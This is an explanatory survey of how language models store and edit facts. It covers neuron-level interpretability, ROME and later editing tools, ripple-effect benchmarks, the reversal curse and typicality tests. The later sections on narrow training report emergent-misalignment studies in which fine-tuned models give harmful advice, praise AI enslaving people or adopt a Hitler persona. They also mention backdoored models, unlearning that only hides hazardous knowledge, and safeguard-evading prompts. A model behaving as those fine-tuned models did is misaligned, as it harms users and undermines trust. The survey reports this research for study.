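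Tigges and colleagues also sorted each neuron's firings into modes, according to which components drove the neuron and which used its output. Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Grouping firings by function is better than grouping them by theme because it depends less on what an observer finds similar. The analysis also includes randomly chosen directions as a baseline. They still describe some neurons as genuinely polysemantic.

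When the researchers removed the weakest 92.2 per cent of MLP firings on each run of the model, its prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent, so the weak firings matter little on average. If many of a neuron's responses to related things are weak, as with the Titanic and steam engines, most of those responses have little effect on how the model predicts ordinary text. A neuron may then work more like a narrow record than its full range of responses suggests.

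However, an average error can hide damage to rare facts. If one word in a thousand depended on a rare fact, the error on those words could triple and the average would rise by only about 0.2 per cent. A model is also most likely to fall back on what is typical when a fact is rare, so the average doesn't show whether weak firings matter for filling in such facts.

Reactions to the essay split roughly by profession. thezvi quotes two people at OpenAI who thought it might be a historic moment for the field, and Evžen Wybitul, who said interpretability researchers were calling it "fine". thezvi considers the work solid but overstated, and objects to treating the rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent as a like-for-like improvement. The lower figure came from a much older model and counted neurons whose firing a short explanation could mostly predict, while the higher one counts poles that seem to have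 one main job. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, though enthusiastic, acknowledges that Cammarata may be wrong, or right about the neurons but wrong about what they imply.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts Goodfire used. A neuron may look simple on ordinary prose and behave differently on material unlike anything in training. The post suggests trying nonsense text, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, and new patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. For the claim about storage, the missing test is on questions about obscure people and places, where association and discrete records predict different errors.

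*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares neurons in AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, with principal components, the directions along which the network's activity varies most. Explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder to understand. This doesn't directly contradict Cammarata, who blames the design of early image models for their messy neurons, but it does mean that not all neural networks have clean neurons.

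### How few neurons a task needs

Before the Goodfire essay, Arora and colleagues had found that neurons were better units of analysis than researchers had assumed. They looked for the smallest circuit, or set of components, that could make Llama 3.1 8B choose the right verb in phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars have". They measured how much higher the logit for "have" was than the logit for "has".

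To test a circuit, they fixed every component outside it at its average value and checked whether the preference remained. Suppose the full model favours "have" by 4 logits and has no preference when every component is fixed at its average. A circuit that favours "have" by 3.8 logits on its own has a faithfulness of 3.8/4, or 0.95. They then did the reverse, fixing only the circuit at its average. If the rest of the model favours "have" by 0.2 logits, the circuit's completeness score is 0.2/4, or 0.05. A perfect circuit would have a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness score of 0.

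About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons came close to perfect on both. The researchers counted a neuron once for each word position where it mattered. It took about as many features from a sparse autoencoder to do as well. Earlier studies needed circuits about a hundred times larger because they measured the MLP layer's output, after the neurons' vectors had been added together, instead of how strongly each neuron fired.

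Arora and colleagues also repeated the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which Lindsey and colleagues had traced with learned features. In Llama, small sets of neurons handled single steps, such as getting from the city to its state, and changing their activations could change the answer. So a few neurons among hundreds of thousands can carry out the important parts of a computation. But a small circuit for one question fits either kind of storage, because the model might use the same neurons for every other question about Texas.

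### What a neuron adds to a fact

Shone and Dunlap (2026) addressed the question of storage more directly in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. Most earlier work was on what makes a neuron fire, but they studied what it then adds to the residual stream. They interpreted each neuron's vector with a tool called the J-lens and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

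A neuron has one fixed output vector, so if it fires in the same direction on two unrelated texts, it makes the same kind of contribution to both. A neuron that fires on many unrelated texts may therefore still have a simple effect. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Under superposition, a neuron that pushed the model towards "Italy" would often also push it towards an unrelated concept.

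They also found that a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers. This helps explain how additive recall can work across a deep network. An early neuron and a late one can both contribute to "Italy", and their contributions add up because both layers use nearly the same direction for it.

Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, as one would expect if the right answer has many small sources. In the earlier toy example, Italy's logit was 6 and its nearest rivals had 4. Suppose the Colosseum's contribution to Italy's logit came from six neurons that each added 0.5. Switching off one would lower the logit only to 5.5, and an experimenter would have to switch off five before another country won. A search for a single neuron that holds the fact would find nothing, even though all six contribute to the answer.

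Shone and Dunlap report that when a fact was spread over many neurons, those neurons generally stood for concepts related to it. This favours association, since such neurons are presumably useful for other facts about the same concepts. If they served only that one fact, it could still be discrete despite being spread out. The finding also goes against the idea that a fact is unreadable because the model has scattered it at random.

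Some of this relatedness may come from how researchers find the neurons. A neuron matters to the answer "Italy" largely because its vector raises the score of "Italy", so it will tend to seem related to Italy whatever else it does. A stronger test would be to switch off the neurons behind one fact and check whether this impairs the model's recall of other facts about the same country more than its recall of unrelated facts.

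Two facts can share a component without being related in the ordinary sense. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct helps the model answer "John" to questions about both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's gate is open only when it fires negatively, so it helps by subtracting its vector. An automated description of what makes the neuron fire does not mention John, so a researcher who relied on it would miss what the two cases have in common.

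This neuron does not hold a discrete fact, because changing its vector would alter what it contributes to both the password program and the Gospel. A discrete record of the program could be changed without affecting the Gospel. A database can also store the word "John" once and have two rows point to it, but each row has its own pointer, while both questions activate this neuron through the same input weights.

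The two questions have the same next word, "John", but their subjects are not related in meaning. Password crackers are not typically evangelists, and knowing about one doesn't help anyone guess a property of the other. Training rewards the model for predicting the next word, and a neuron that makes "John" more likely reduces the error on both questions. Training therefore favors using the same neuron for both, regardless of their subjects.

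The neuron fits the broad idea of an association, but it is evidence against the narrower idea that models organise everything by what is typical of a category. It also suggests that editing a fact about software could affect an otherwise unrelated fact about the Bible because both have the same answer. But many neurons contribute to each fact, so altering this one might not be enough to change either answer.

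### Clean neurons in a crowded stream

Even if nearly every neuron had one clear meaning, superposition could still exist in the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, each vector in the stream has 4,096 numbers, so at most 4,096 directions can be at right angles to one another. The model's roughly 459,000 neurons all write to that stream, 112 for every dimension. Many of the directions they write along must therefore overlap, so writing along one slightly changes what later layers read along others.

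The debate about neurons is therefore about how often unrelated things share a neuron, not whether networks ever pack features together. Cammarata and Shone and Dunlap have fairly good evidence that this sharing is less common than researchers believed. A tidy version of the associative view would require that related facts share neurons and unrelated facts never interfere, and their evidence does not show that.

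### Pushing one neuron at a time

In one online collection, experimenters looked for what single neurons contribute by pushing each of a model's 442,368 MLP neurons up and then down, one at a time, and asking the model "Who are you?". Of the 884,736 replies, 34,220 (about 4 per cent) gave an identity other than an AI, and slightly more, 35,074, were off topic.

In *Talkie Persona Library*, Benjamin Breen tried the same thing with Talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1931. He began with 400 neurons chosen at random, ten from each of the model's 40 layers, and later added others from the layers that seemed most promising. The personas he collected include an Egyptian sin-cleanser, a water-hen, the Mayor of Vanity, and Rebellion personified.

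The obvious reading is that each neuron stores a character. But the push did not involve the neuron's usual job of responding to text. Breen took the fixed vector **w** of a neuron and added it directly to the residual stream **h** at every word of the prompt and the reply:

**h** + *c***w**, where *c* = ±α*r* / ‖**w**‖

Here ‖**w**‖ is the length of the neuron's vector, *r* is the typical length of the residual stream at that layer, and α (alpha) sets the strength. Breen started with α at 1.25 and reduced it if the reply made no sense. At 1.25, the push from one neuron is a quarter longer than the typical residual stream, which holds everything the model has built up by that layer. He notes that this can take a model outside the range of what happens naturally.

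A push like this can show that a direction is enough to produce a persona, but not that the model normally uses the neuron for it. One fixed vector is unlikely to contain the persona's name, job and way of speaking. More plausibly, it shifts the model towards a kind of character, and the rest of the network fills in the details that usually go with it, just as the word "basketball" led to a height and a college. If so, the collections are weak evidence that models fill in details this way and almost no evidence about where a model stores any particular character.

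An assistant model normally describes itself as an AI, so any other identity stands out. But Talkie normally answers as a person of its time, because its training text was written by people who had never encountered a chatbot. As Breen points out, counting its personas therefore doesn't measure the effect of the push. He ran controls with no push, which give the right baseline. A push of the same length in a random direction would be a useful further control, since any large enough disturbance might produce a strange character.

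Breen used an AI model to rate the replies, and no human reviewers have independently checked its labels. He also states that a label describes only one reply and does not establish what the neuron does. Weaker pushes can still be useful. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons' own vectors could steer a model's behaviour about as well as directions trained for that purpose.

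## What happens when one fact is changed

Changing a neuron's activation affects a model only while the change is applied. Researchers can also change the weights permanently, then ask the model about things they did not mean to alter. This is the most direct test of whether one change affects related knowledge.

### Writing an association into one layer

The best-known tool for changing a single fact in a language model is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced it to test whether the MLP layers identified by causal tracing store facts. ROME takes a false statement, such as "Seattle's Space Needle is in Paris", and alters one MLP layer so that the model gives the new answer.

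ROME first records how strongly each neuron in the layer fires at the last position of the subject's name, averaged over 50 short random texts placed before the name. These firing strengths together form the key, **k**₀, whereas earlier work treated each neuron's input weights as a key. ROME then searches for an output vector, **v**₀, that makes the model answer "Paris" without changing how it completes "The Space Needle is a". Finally, it changes the layer so that **k**₀ produces **v**₀.

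If **W** is the table of the neurons' fixed vectors, the layer adds **Wk** to the residual stream whenever its firing pattern is **k**. ROME replaces **W** with

**Ŵ** = **W** + **Λ**(**C**⁻¹**k**₀)ᵀ

The vector **Λ** is the difference between the desired output and the old one, scaled so that **Ŵk**₀ equals **v**₀. The table **C** summarises which neurons fire strongly, and which fire together, across a large sample of Wikipedia. The edit therefore shifts the fixed vectors of many neurons along the same direction, each by its own amount, rather than overwriting a record in one place.

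The formula also gives the spill-over within the edited layer. If another subject's name produces the firing pattern **k**, the layer's output for that subject changes by this fraction of the change for the edited one:

*s* = (**k**₀ᵀ**C**⁻¹**k**) / (**k**₀ᵀ**C**⁻¹**k**₀)

In an invented layer with two neurons, one fires for physicists in general and the other mainly for Pierre Curie. Curie's pattern is (2, 1) and another physicist's is (2, 0). Without **C**, an edit to Curie would change the other physicist 4/5, or 80 per cent, as much. If **C** has an entry of 100 for the common neuron, 1 for the rare one, and 0 elsewhere, the fraction falls to 0.04/1.04, or about 4 per cent. ROME confines an edit to one subject largely by using whatever sets that subject apart. Little spillover after a ROME edit is therefore weak evidence that the model had kept the facts separate beforehand.

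Meng and colleagues tested several tools on CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements. After each edit, they checked whether the model preferred the new answer to the old one, whether it still did when they reworded the question, and whether neighbouring subjects kept the old answer. An edit that moves Paris out of France, for example, should leave Marseille there. These are the results for 2,000 edits to GPT-J:

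| Method | New answer preferred | Same, reworded | Neighbours keep old answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on the change | 99.6% | 47.9% | 78.6% |
| ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on new examples. When nothing limited how much the model could change, fine-tuning spread the new answer to most of the neighbours, the kind of unwarranted spread we would expect if models store facts as associations. But it also made the model's writing much more repetitive, so general damage to the model may explain part of the spread. ROME lowered the neighbours' score by only about four points, so how far a change spreads evidently depends a great deal on the editing method.

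The scores are also lenient, because the new answer only has to become more probable than the old one, even if the model would actually write something else. The text that edited models write shows more of what an edit changes. Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, so that Pierre Curie's area of work was medicine. The model then wrote that Curie had collaborated with Joseph Lister, the pioneer of antiseptic surgery, and that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. Nothing in the edit mentioned Lister or vaccines, but both suit a famous medical man of the period. The edit had spread to other claims about Curie, but it didn't change the model's answer about Robert Millikan, another physicist, whom the model still wrongly described as an astronomer.

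Meng and colleagues also measured this tendency across their edits, since one passage of text proves little. They compared what a model wrote about each edited subject with reference texts about other subjects that do have the new property. On a scale where 100 means the same mix of words, the similarity rose from 29.8 to 43.0 after editing in GPT-J. They count the rise as a success, since a model that has learned that Curie was a doctor ought to write about him as one. But the measure can't distinguish applying the new fact from inventing details, and a model could raise its score just by repeating the word "medicine". Meng and colleagues warn that even after a successful edit, a model will guess plausible new facts that have no basis.

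### Editing a fact where it isn't stored

ROME's edits worked in roughly the layers where causal tracing had found the facts, which seemed to confirm the tracing. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether this held for individual facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They took 652 facts that GPT-J could state correctly, traced each one through the model's layers, and tried to edit each at nine layers. If an edit overwrites a stored fact, it should work best where tracing finds that fact.

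Edits were not more successful at layers where tracing had found stronger signs of the fact. At layer 6, ROME's usual target in this model, the correlation between tracing and success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent. ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, including layers where tracing had found little sign of many of the facts.

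The result is less surprising than it sounds, because tracing has little left to predict when nearly every edit works. But Hase and colleagues found much the same with other editing methods, models and measures of success. They also tried a task closer to tracing, in which an edit had to restore the right answer after noise had distorted the subject's name. On this task tracing predicted success to some extent, though the choice of layer still mattered far more.

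An edit can work in the wrong place because it doesn't have to remove anything. In the earlier toy example about the Colosseum, Italy had a logit of 6 and France had 4. If an edit adds 5 to France, the model answers "France" with a probability of 94 per cent, but Italy's logit is still 6 and everything that contributed to it is still there. So a successful edit shows that a layer can influence an answer, but gives little evidence about whether the layer held the answer before. This removes much of the support that ROME gave to the idea that each fact is stored in a specific place. It doesn't establish that facts are spread out, since Hase and colleagues relied on tracing to locate each fact.

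### Consequences that fail to follow

Changing one fact can require changing others. If Lionel Messi moves from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, he also changes league and probably country. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) calls such consequences ripple effects. RippleEdits, its benchmark of 5,000 edits, tests whether a model makes the changes an edit implies and leaves the rest alone. The paper tested three methods of editing a model's weights. They could all insert a fact, but did poorly on most of these tests.

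Newer methods still have trouble. *SUIT* (2025) reports scores for three methods on 100 single edits about well-known subjects. MEMIT succeeds ROME and can write many facts at once, AlphaEdit adds protection for knowledge that should stay the same, and SUIT is designed to restrict each edit to the relevant part of the model's vectors. The examples in the table come from Cohen and colleagues and suppose that an edit has given the singer Prince a new sibling.

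| What the test asks about | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical implications: the new sibling's siblings | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| A further fact about the new answer: the profession of Prince's sibling | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| An indirect description: the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Another name: the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson | 0.13 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
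| Other correct answers: Tyka Nelson, Prince's real sister | 0.07 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Facts that should not change: Prince's mother | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

AlphaEdit and SUIT applied the change to other names for the subject every time, but got its logical implications right only about a quarter of the time. The zeros for indirect descriptions may occur because a ROME-type edit takes effect when the model processes the subject's name, which "the founder of Paisley Park Records" doesn't contain. By the time the model has identified the founder as Prince, processing may already be past the edited layers.

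In 2024, Eden Biran and colleagues found evidence for this kind of problem in unedited models. Copying a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one produced the right answer for up to 66 per cent of the two-step questions that a model had got wrong. The problem would also explain why AlphaEdit correctly answers about half of the questions about the profession of Prince's sibling, since those contain his name. A score of exactly zero for three different methods is odd, though, and could partly reflect a small number of questions or strict marking. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) describes the same trend across earlier work, in which edited models did worse as questions required more steps.

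Cohen and colleagues got their best scores by leaving the weights alone and putting the new fact in the prompt, although these scores also left much room for improvement. Models can therefore work out many of the consequences of a fact when it is in the prompt, but changing their weights doesn't lead them to work out those consequences in advance and store them.

A table of discrete facts would also miss these consequences, so missing them isn't evidence that the model stores associations. If one row gives Messi's team and another gives his country of residence, changing the team leaves the country unchanged unless a separate program updates it. The bottom row of the scores is harder to explain if facts are stored discretely. After an edit with AlphaEdit or SUIT, the model gave wrong answers to 40 to 50 per cent of the questions whose answers should have stayed the same. There is no score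 for the unedited model, though, so some of those errors may be unrelated to the edit.

By 2026, engineers were dealing with the two problems together. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) uses an edit that changes the president of the United States from Biden to Trump. Its method uses logical rules to list facts that must also change, such as the first lady. It also lists nearby facts that must not change, such as the capital and the currency, which are at risk because they share parameters with the edited fact. Engineers would have less need for such lists if the weights already separated the consequences of an edit from facts that are merely nearby. Researchers have also used the term "ripple effect" for both required and unwanted changes. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024)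 uses it for unwanted changes to other facts, and says that editing methods aim to eliminate it completely.

### Facts learned in one direction

An editing tool may produce effects that ordinary learning would not. Lukas Berglund and his colleagues avoided this problem in their study of the reversal curse by using normal training. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about invented people, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of a nonexistent film, and worded each fact in many ways. When the training sentences put the description before the name, the model gave the correct name from the description 97 per cent of the time. When it was given the name and asked for the description, it was right 0.1 per cent of the time.

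Accuracy alone might have missed some weaker learning, but the model's probabilities showed no sign of it either. For questions in the reverse direction, the model gave the correct name no higher a probability than a name picked at random from the other invented people. A milder version of the problem appeared with real celebrities. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 per cent of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's famous son. This comparison is less controlled, because people seldom write about the mother except in articles about her son.

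The reversal curse is good evidence that training creates one-way links, each from a cue to what follows it. ROME's edits are also one-way. Meng and colleagues found that they had to make separate edits for "The Space Needle is in Seattle" and for a sentence that goes from Seattle to the Space Needle. One-way links fit the definition of an association, but they don't rule out discrete records, which can also be hard to search in reverse. A printed phone book, for example, has a separate entry for each person but is nearly useless for looking up a name from a number.

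Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li's experiments with invented biographies show that the cue a model learns depends on how varied its training text is. When each of 100,000 people had a single biography, the model correctly answered about 10 per cent of questions about details such as a person's employer. This rose to about 97 per cent when each person had five biographies that differed in wording and sentence order.

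To find out why, the researchers trained simple classifiers to read a person's details from the model's vectors. When the model had trained on several versions of each biography, the classifiers could read the employer from the vector at the person's name. When it had trained on only one version, they could often read the employer only after the model had processed the earlier sentences of the biography. That model had linked the employer to all the words before it, which predict the employer perfectly if they never vary. When the wording and order change, only the name still predicts the employer every time.

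Having several versions of some people's biographies also helped the model answer questions about people who had only one. So the model had partly learned a general way of attaching details to names, which it used for everyone. Facts can share this machinery for storage and recall, much as they share functions for decoding, without blending together. The 97 per cent also shows, as recited training text does, that a model can store particulars that no stereotype would supply, and here it could recall them when asked a question.

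### How deep an implanted fact goes

In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Stewart Slocum and colleagues compared three ways of implanting a false fact in a language model: putting the claim in the prompt, editing the model's weights with AlphaEdit, and fine-tuning the model on synthetic documents. Another model writes these documents, such as articles and textbook passages, as though the claim were true.

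Three kinds of test measured how deeply a model held the claim. The first checked whether the model used the claim in related tasks, including rough estimates that depended on it several steps away. The second checked whether the model stuck to the claim when challenged or told to check its own beliefs. The third used simple classifiers, trained to distinguish true statements from false ones by the model's internal vectors, to see how they classified the implanted claim. Prompting and AlphaEdit mostly gave shallow results, while the documents often produced a claim that behaved much like the model's real knowledge on all three tests.

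The documents had a large advantage because text written as though a claim is true will mention many of its consequences. A model trained on that text could learn those consequences as separate facts instead of deriving them. If so, the success of the documents doesn't contradict the failures on RippleEdits. Either way, a model seems to learn a claim deeply when training links it to many other things, as with the reworded biographies.

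Plausibility also mattered. When the claim contradicted basic knowledge, such as how gravity works, it did not hold up well under questioning, and the classifiers could tell it apart from real knowledge. In a table of discrete facts, a false law of physics would be as easy to add as a false date. In a store of associations, everything the model has learned about falling objects and orbits would make the false law harder to add. Tse's rats also absorbed a new pairing quickly when it fitted what they already knew. But this evidence is only suggestive, because a model could also recognise an absurd claim by reasoning about it, as a person with perfectly separate records might.

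Shallow edits don't meet the same resistance. In nearly every case, ROME made GPT-J prefer statements it had previously rated as unlikely. A model's existing knowledge seems to have much more effect on whether it uses a new claim elsewhere and maintains it than on whether it repeats the claim when asked directly.

### Narrow training with wide effects

Some changes spread much further than intended. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were what they called misaligned, such as harmful advice or praise for the idea of AI enslaving people. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a larger set of questions chosen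 in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6 per cent. They named the effect emergent misalignment.

The control experiments help explain this result. A model fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned, so the cause wasn't fine-tuning on code in general. Another model learned to write the same insecure code, but for users who said they needed it for a computer security class, and it gave almost no misaligned answers. The difference was in the sort of assistant who would supply the code, since someone who secretly gives a beginner dangerous code is probably careless or malicious, while someone who provides it for a lesson is just helping.

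OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports the effect with other kinds of bad advice too. After GPT-4o learned to give wrong information about car maintenance, a user asked it for quick ways to make money, and its first three suggestions were robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to look for what had changed inside the model, and found a set of features that became more active in the misaligned models, which they call "misaligned persona" features. Pushing the model toward one of these features made it more misaligned, and pushing it away made it less so. In the accompanying paper, Miles Wang and colleagues note that the feature was normally most active on quotations from morally questionable characters.

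This is stronger evidence than a persona that appears when someone activates a single neuron very strongly, because ordinary fine-tuning alone raised the feature's activity, and reversing the change reduced the behaviour. OpenAI also found that further training on correct information could move the model back towards its normal behaviour. On this account, the original fine-tuning strengthened a character that the model had already learned from its training text, and the character's other traits came with it, rather than being taught as separate vices.

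The same thing can happen when the training data involves no wrongdoing. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and another group of colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on about 200 obsolete bird names from a nineteenth-century book. The model then answered unrelated questions as though it were living in that century more than half the time. Asked about recent inventions, it might mention the electrical telegraph. Training on modern bird names did not have this effect, so it came from the age of the names rather than the subject of birds.

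The bird names fit at least two descriptions of the speaker. He might live in the nineteenth century (*H*₁), or he might be a modern person who uses old names for birds and is otherwise up to date (*H*₂). Bayes' rule gives the odds between them after seeing the training examples, *D*:

Pr(*H*₁ | *D*) / Pr(*H*₂ | *D*) = [Pr(*D* | *H*₁) / Pr(*D* | *H*₂)] × [Pr(*H*₁) / Pr(*H*₂)]

Both speakers would use the same bird names, so the first ratio on the right is 1 however many names are in the training data, and the odds depend only on which speaker was more likely beforehand. If the Victorian was four times as likely as the modern person with the odd habit, he still is after 200 bird names, and the model would give Victorian answers 80 per cent of the time. The numbers are invented and a network doesn't carry out this calculation, but it shows why more examples of the same narrow kind needn't make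 the effect narrower. Adding modern answers on other subjects would narrow it, because only the modern speaker would give them.

In another experiment, they trained a model on 90 harmless answers about a person's life, such as a liking for Wagner, that together matched Adolf Hitler but did not individually identify him. The model took on his character and became misaligned more broadly. Here the missing details came from one individual, so a table could also supply them by finding the row that fits the clues and copying out the rest. The bird names are better evidence for stereotypes in the wide sense, since no single person's record would supply the answers of a typical Victorian.

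Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. They used models that researchers had deliberately given a known quirk: emergent misalignment, a backdoor (a behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off), or a trait picked up from seemingly unrelated training data. They conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had from pretraining. The neurons also helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours.

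Reusing neurons across subjects would explain why narrow training has wide effects. If a neuron already contributes to dishonest replies on many subjects, training that strengthens it for car repairs will probably strengthen it for the others too. Saxe and colleagues' networks similarly learned patterns shared by many items sooner than patterns that set a single item apart. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge appear to hide it rather than remove it.

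### Too little and too much

After an edit, a language model may credit Pierre Curie with a vaccine, even though nothing in the edit implies it. It may also fail to name the siblings of a record company's founder, even though their names follow from the edit. The model misses logical consequences of the change while adding facts that typically accompany the edited one but don't follow from it. Someone updating a database with a good reasoning program would expect it to infer the consequences without adding those other facts.

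*Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) offers an explanation that covers both. For any statement, one can calculate its gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights would do most to make the statement more likely. Suppose that training on a new fact moves the weights by a small step η (eta) along its gradient, **g**₁. If another statement has the gradient **g**₂, its log-probability changes by approximately

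η(**g**₁ · **g**₂)

The second statement becomes more likely if the two gradients point in similar directions, is unaffected if they are at right angles, and becomes less likely if they point in opposite directions. The paper measures this similarity with the cosine, **g**₁ · **g**₂ divided by the product of their lengths, and finds that it strongly indicates which facts will change together.

This product does not depend on logic. An edit that makes the actor Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria can also make the model more likely to say "Syria" when asked where he is not a citizen, because the two sentences use largely the same weights. The paper confirmed that edits spread to negated sentences in this way, although they should make the new answer less likely there. Sentences about medicine and vaccines presumably share many weights too, but the steps from a record company to its founder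 and then to his siblings may share very few with the edited sentence. Shone and Dunlap found that the neurons behind a fact mostly stand for related concepts, as one would expect if these overlaps follow meaning more than logic.

If this is right, a model should get the consequences of an edited fact right when they are also commonly associated with that fact. After an edit that moves a footballer to Miami, a model should be fairly good at placing him in the United States, since Miami and the United States are closely associated. It should do worse at naming who now wears his old shirt number in Paris, even if the prompt supplies everything needed to work that out from the new fact. To test this fairly, researchers could sort benchmark questions by how strongly the answer is associated with the new fact, then compare questions that need the same number of steps.

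However, much of this contrast comes from differences between the experiments. The cases where a changed fact's consequences fail to follow come mainly from tools that alter a few layers and are designed to limit spreading. The cases where too many associated things change come mainly from fine-tuning chat models on hundreds or thousands of examples. Even ROME's small effect on other physicists and its unintended changes to facts about Curie's own life have separate causes. The table **C** limits changes to other people, but nothing limits how the rest of the model processes the new vector at Curie's name.

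An edited model may also miss the consequences of a changed fact because the edit is unnatural. When a real footballer changes clubs, thousands of articles mention his new city, league and teammates, and a model trained on them learns these as further facts. An engineer who edits only the club creates a situation that ordinary training never would. This explains the missing consequences fairly well, and it fits the success of synthetic documents and reworded biographies. It also means that poor scores on RippleEdits are weak evidence about how unedited models store knowledge.

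Damage from an unnatural change explains the accompanying changes less well. Such damage should push answers in no particular direction, but one edited model gave Curie a surgeon for a colleague, and a model trained on old bird names gave answers that fit the century the names came from. The same kind of training on secure code or modern bird names didn't produce these effects. Associations therefore better explain the direction of the changes, while the design of the tools better explains why some changes didn't go further.

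The side effects in these experiments also involve different kinds of knowledge. The claim about Curie's vaccine is about the world, and it comes from a small, old model. The Victorian answers and the bank robbery come from a change in who seems to be speaking. A model that calls the telegraph a recent invention presumably still stores what it learned about later ones, just as an actor in a period play still remembers them. Emergent misalignment and the bird names are therefore good evidence that models store characters as bundles of traits. They are much weaker evidence about how a model stores the date of an invention, since it could store such dates separately and change only which ones it mentions.

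## How models handle typical cases, exceptions and gaps

Researchers have tested language models with many of the questions that psychologists use to study human memory. Most of these tests don't change the model's weights. A model does about the same amount of computation for each word it produces, so researchers usually measure the probability it assigns to an answer rather than its response time.

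### Naming a bear from its properties

Weir and colleagues took properties that people had listed for everyday things and had four versions of BERT and its successor RoBERTa, both now old, fill in the missing noun. For "A ___ has fur", the largest RoBERTa's top guesses were dog, cat and fox. Adding "is big" and "has claws" changed them to cat, bear and lion. After five more properties, including being brown and living in woods, bear came first.

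An answer scored 1 if the right noun came first in the model's list, 1/2 if it came second, 1/3 if it came third, and so on. The largest model's average score over 266 concepts was 0.23 when it was given one property. When given ten, the four models scored between about 0.5 and 0.85. Properties that many people had listed helped more than properties that few had. But a search through a table would improve in much the same way, since each added property rules out more rows.

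The models' mistakes are more informative. When the largest one completed "Everyone knows that a bear has", it gave "teeth" a probability of 36 per cent and "claws" 18 per cent, followed by eyes, ears and horns. Bears don't have horns, but many other large animals do, so the model seems to have filled in a feature from them, although "horns" got only 2 per cent. People most often said "fur", which wasn't among the model's top five. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the survey asked people for properties, while the model only had to complete a sentence.

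### Passing a property down

In 1998 Steven Sloman found that people were more willing to extend a new property from birds to robins than from birds to penguins, though they agreed that both are birds. In a tree like Collins and Quillian's, every kind of bird would inherit the property equally.

In 2023, Kanishka Misra and colleagues studied how models answer questions about whether one category shares a property with another. In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) tested whether the answers depend on category membership or on similarity. They told four models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, that one category was "daxable" and asked whether another was. The word is made up, so the models couldn't have learned the answer in training.

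Half of the 4,032 pairs combined a category with one of its members. The other half combined a category with a non-member, and the researchers chose many non-members that were misleadingly similar to the category. For example, on a measure based on people's judgements, a bee is more similar to birds (0.92) than a penguin is (0.82).

The models gave the right answer for 79 to 90 per cent of the pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. On average they favoured "yes" for members, even dissimilar ones, and usually favoured "no" for non-members, even similar ones, so they were not judging by similarity alone. But similarity still mattered, because "yes" was more probable for similar than for dissimilar cases among both members and non-members.

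The researchers then looked for the part of the residual stream that carries the answer to "Is a robin a kind of bird?". Copying that part into a prompt about birds and orchids should switch the model's answer from "no" to "yes". In the larger Gemma 2 model, such swaps worked 85 per cent of the time on an ordinary mix of pairs and 67 per cent of the time on a harder set of dissimilar members and similar non-members.

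Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that models entangle category membership with similarity. That fits Saxe's theory, in which a new property spreads to items with similar internal patterns. But how strong the entanglement looks depends on the measure. With a measure based on how people use the words, the same model's score fell only from 90 to 85 per cent. The search could also have missed a cleaner signal for membership elsewhere in the model.

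### Interference between similar items

The more facts people learn about a lawyer, the more slowly they recognize each one. In *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect*, Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in language models and suspected that it was a form of typicality. A typical bird such as a robin is easier to confuse with other birds than an ostrich is, because it resembles more of them. Misra and others (2021) had already repeated some of Rosch's experiments on a range of models and found typicality effects in many categories.

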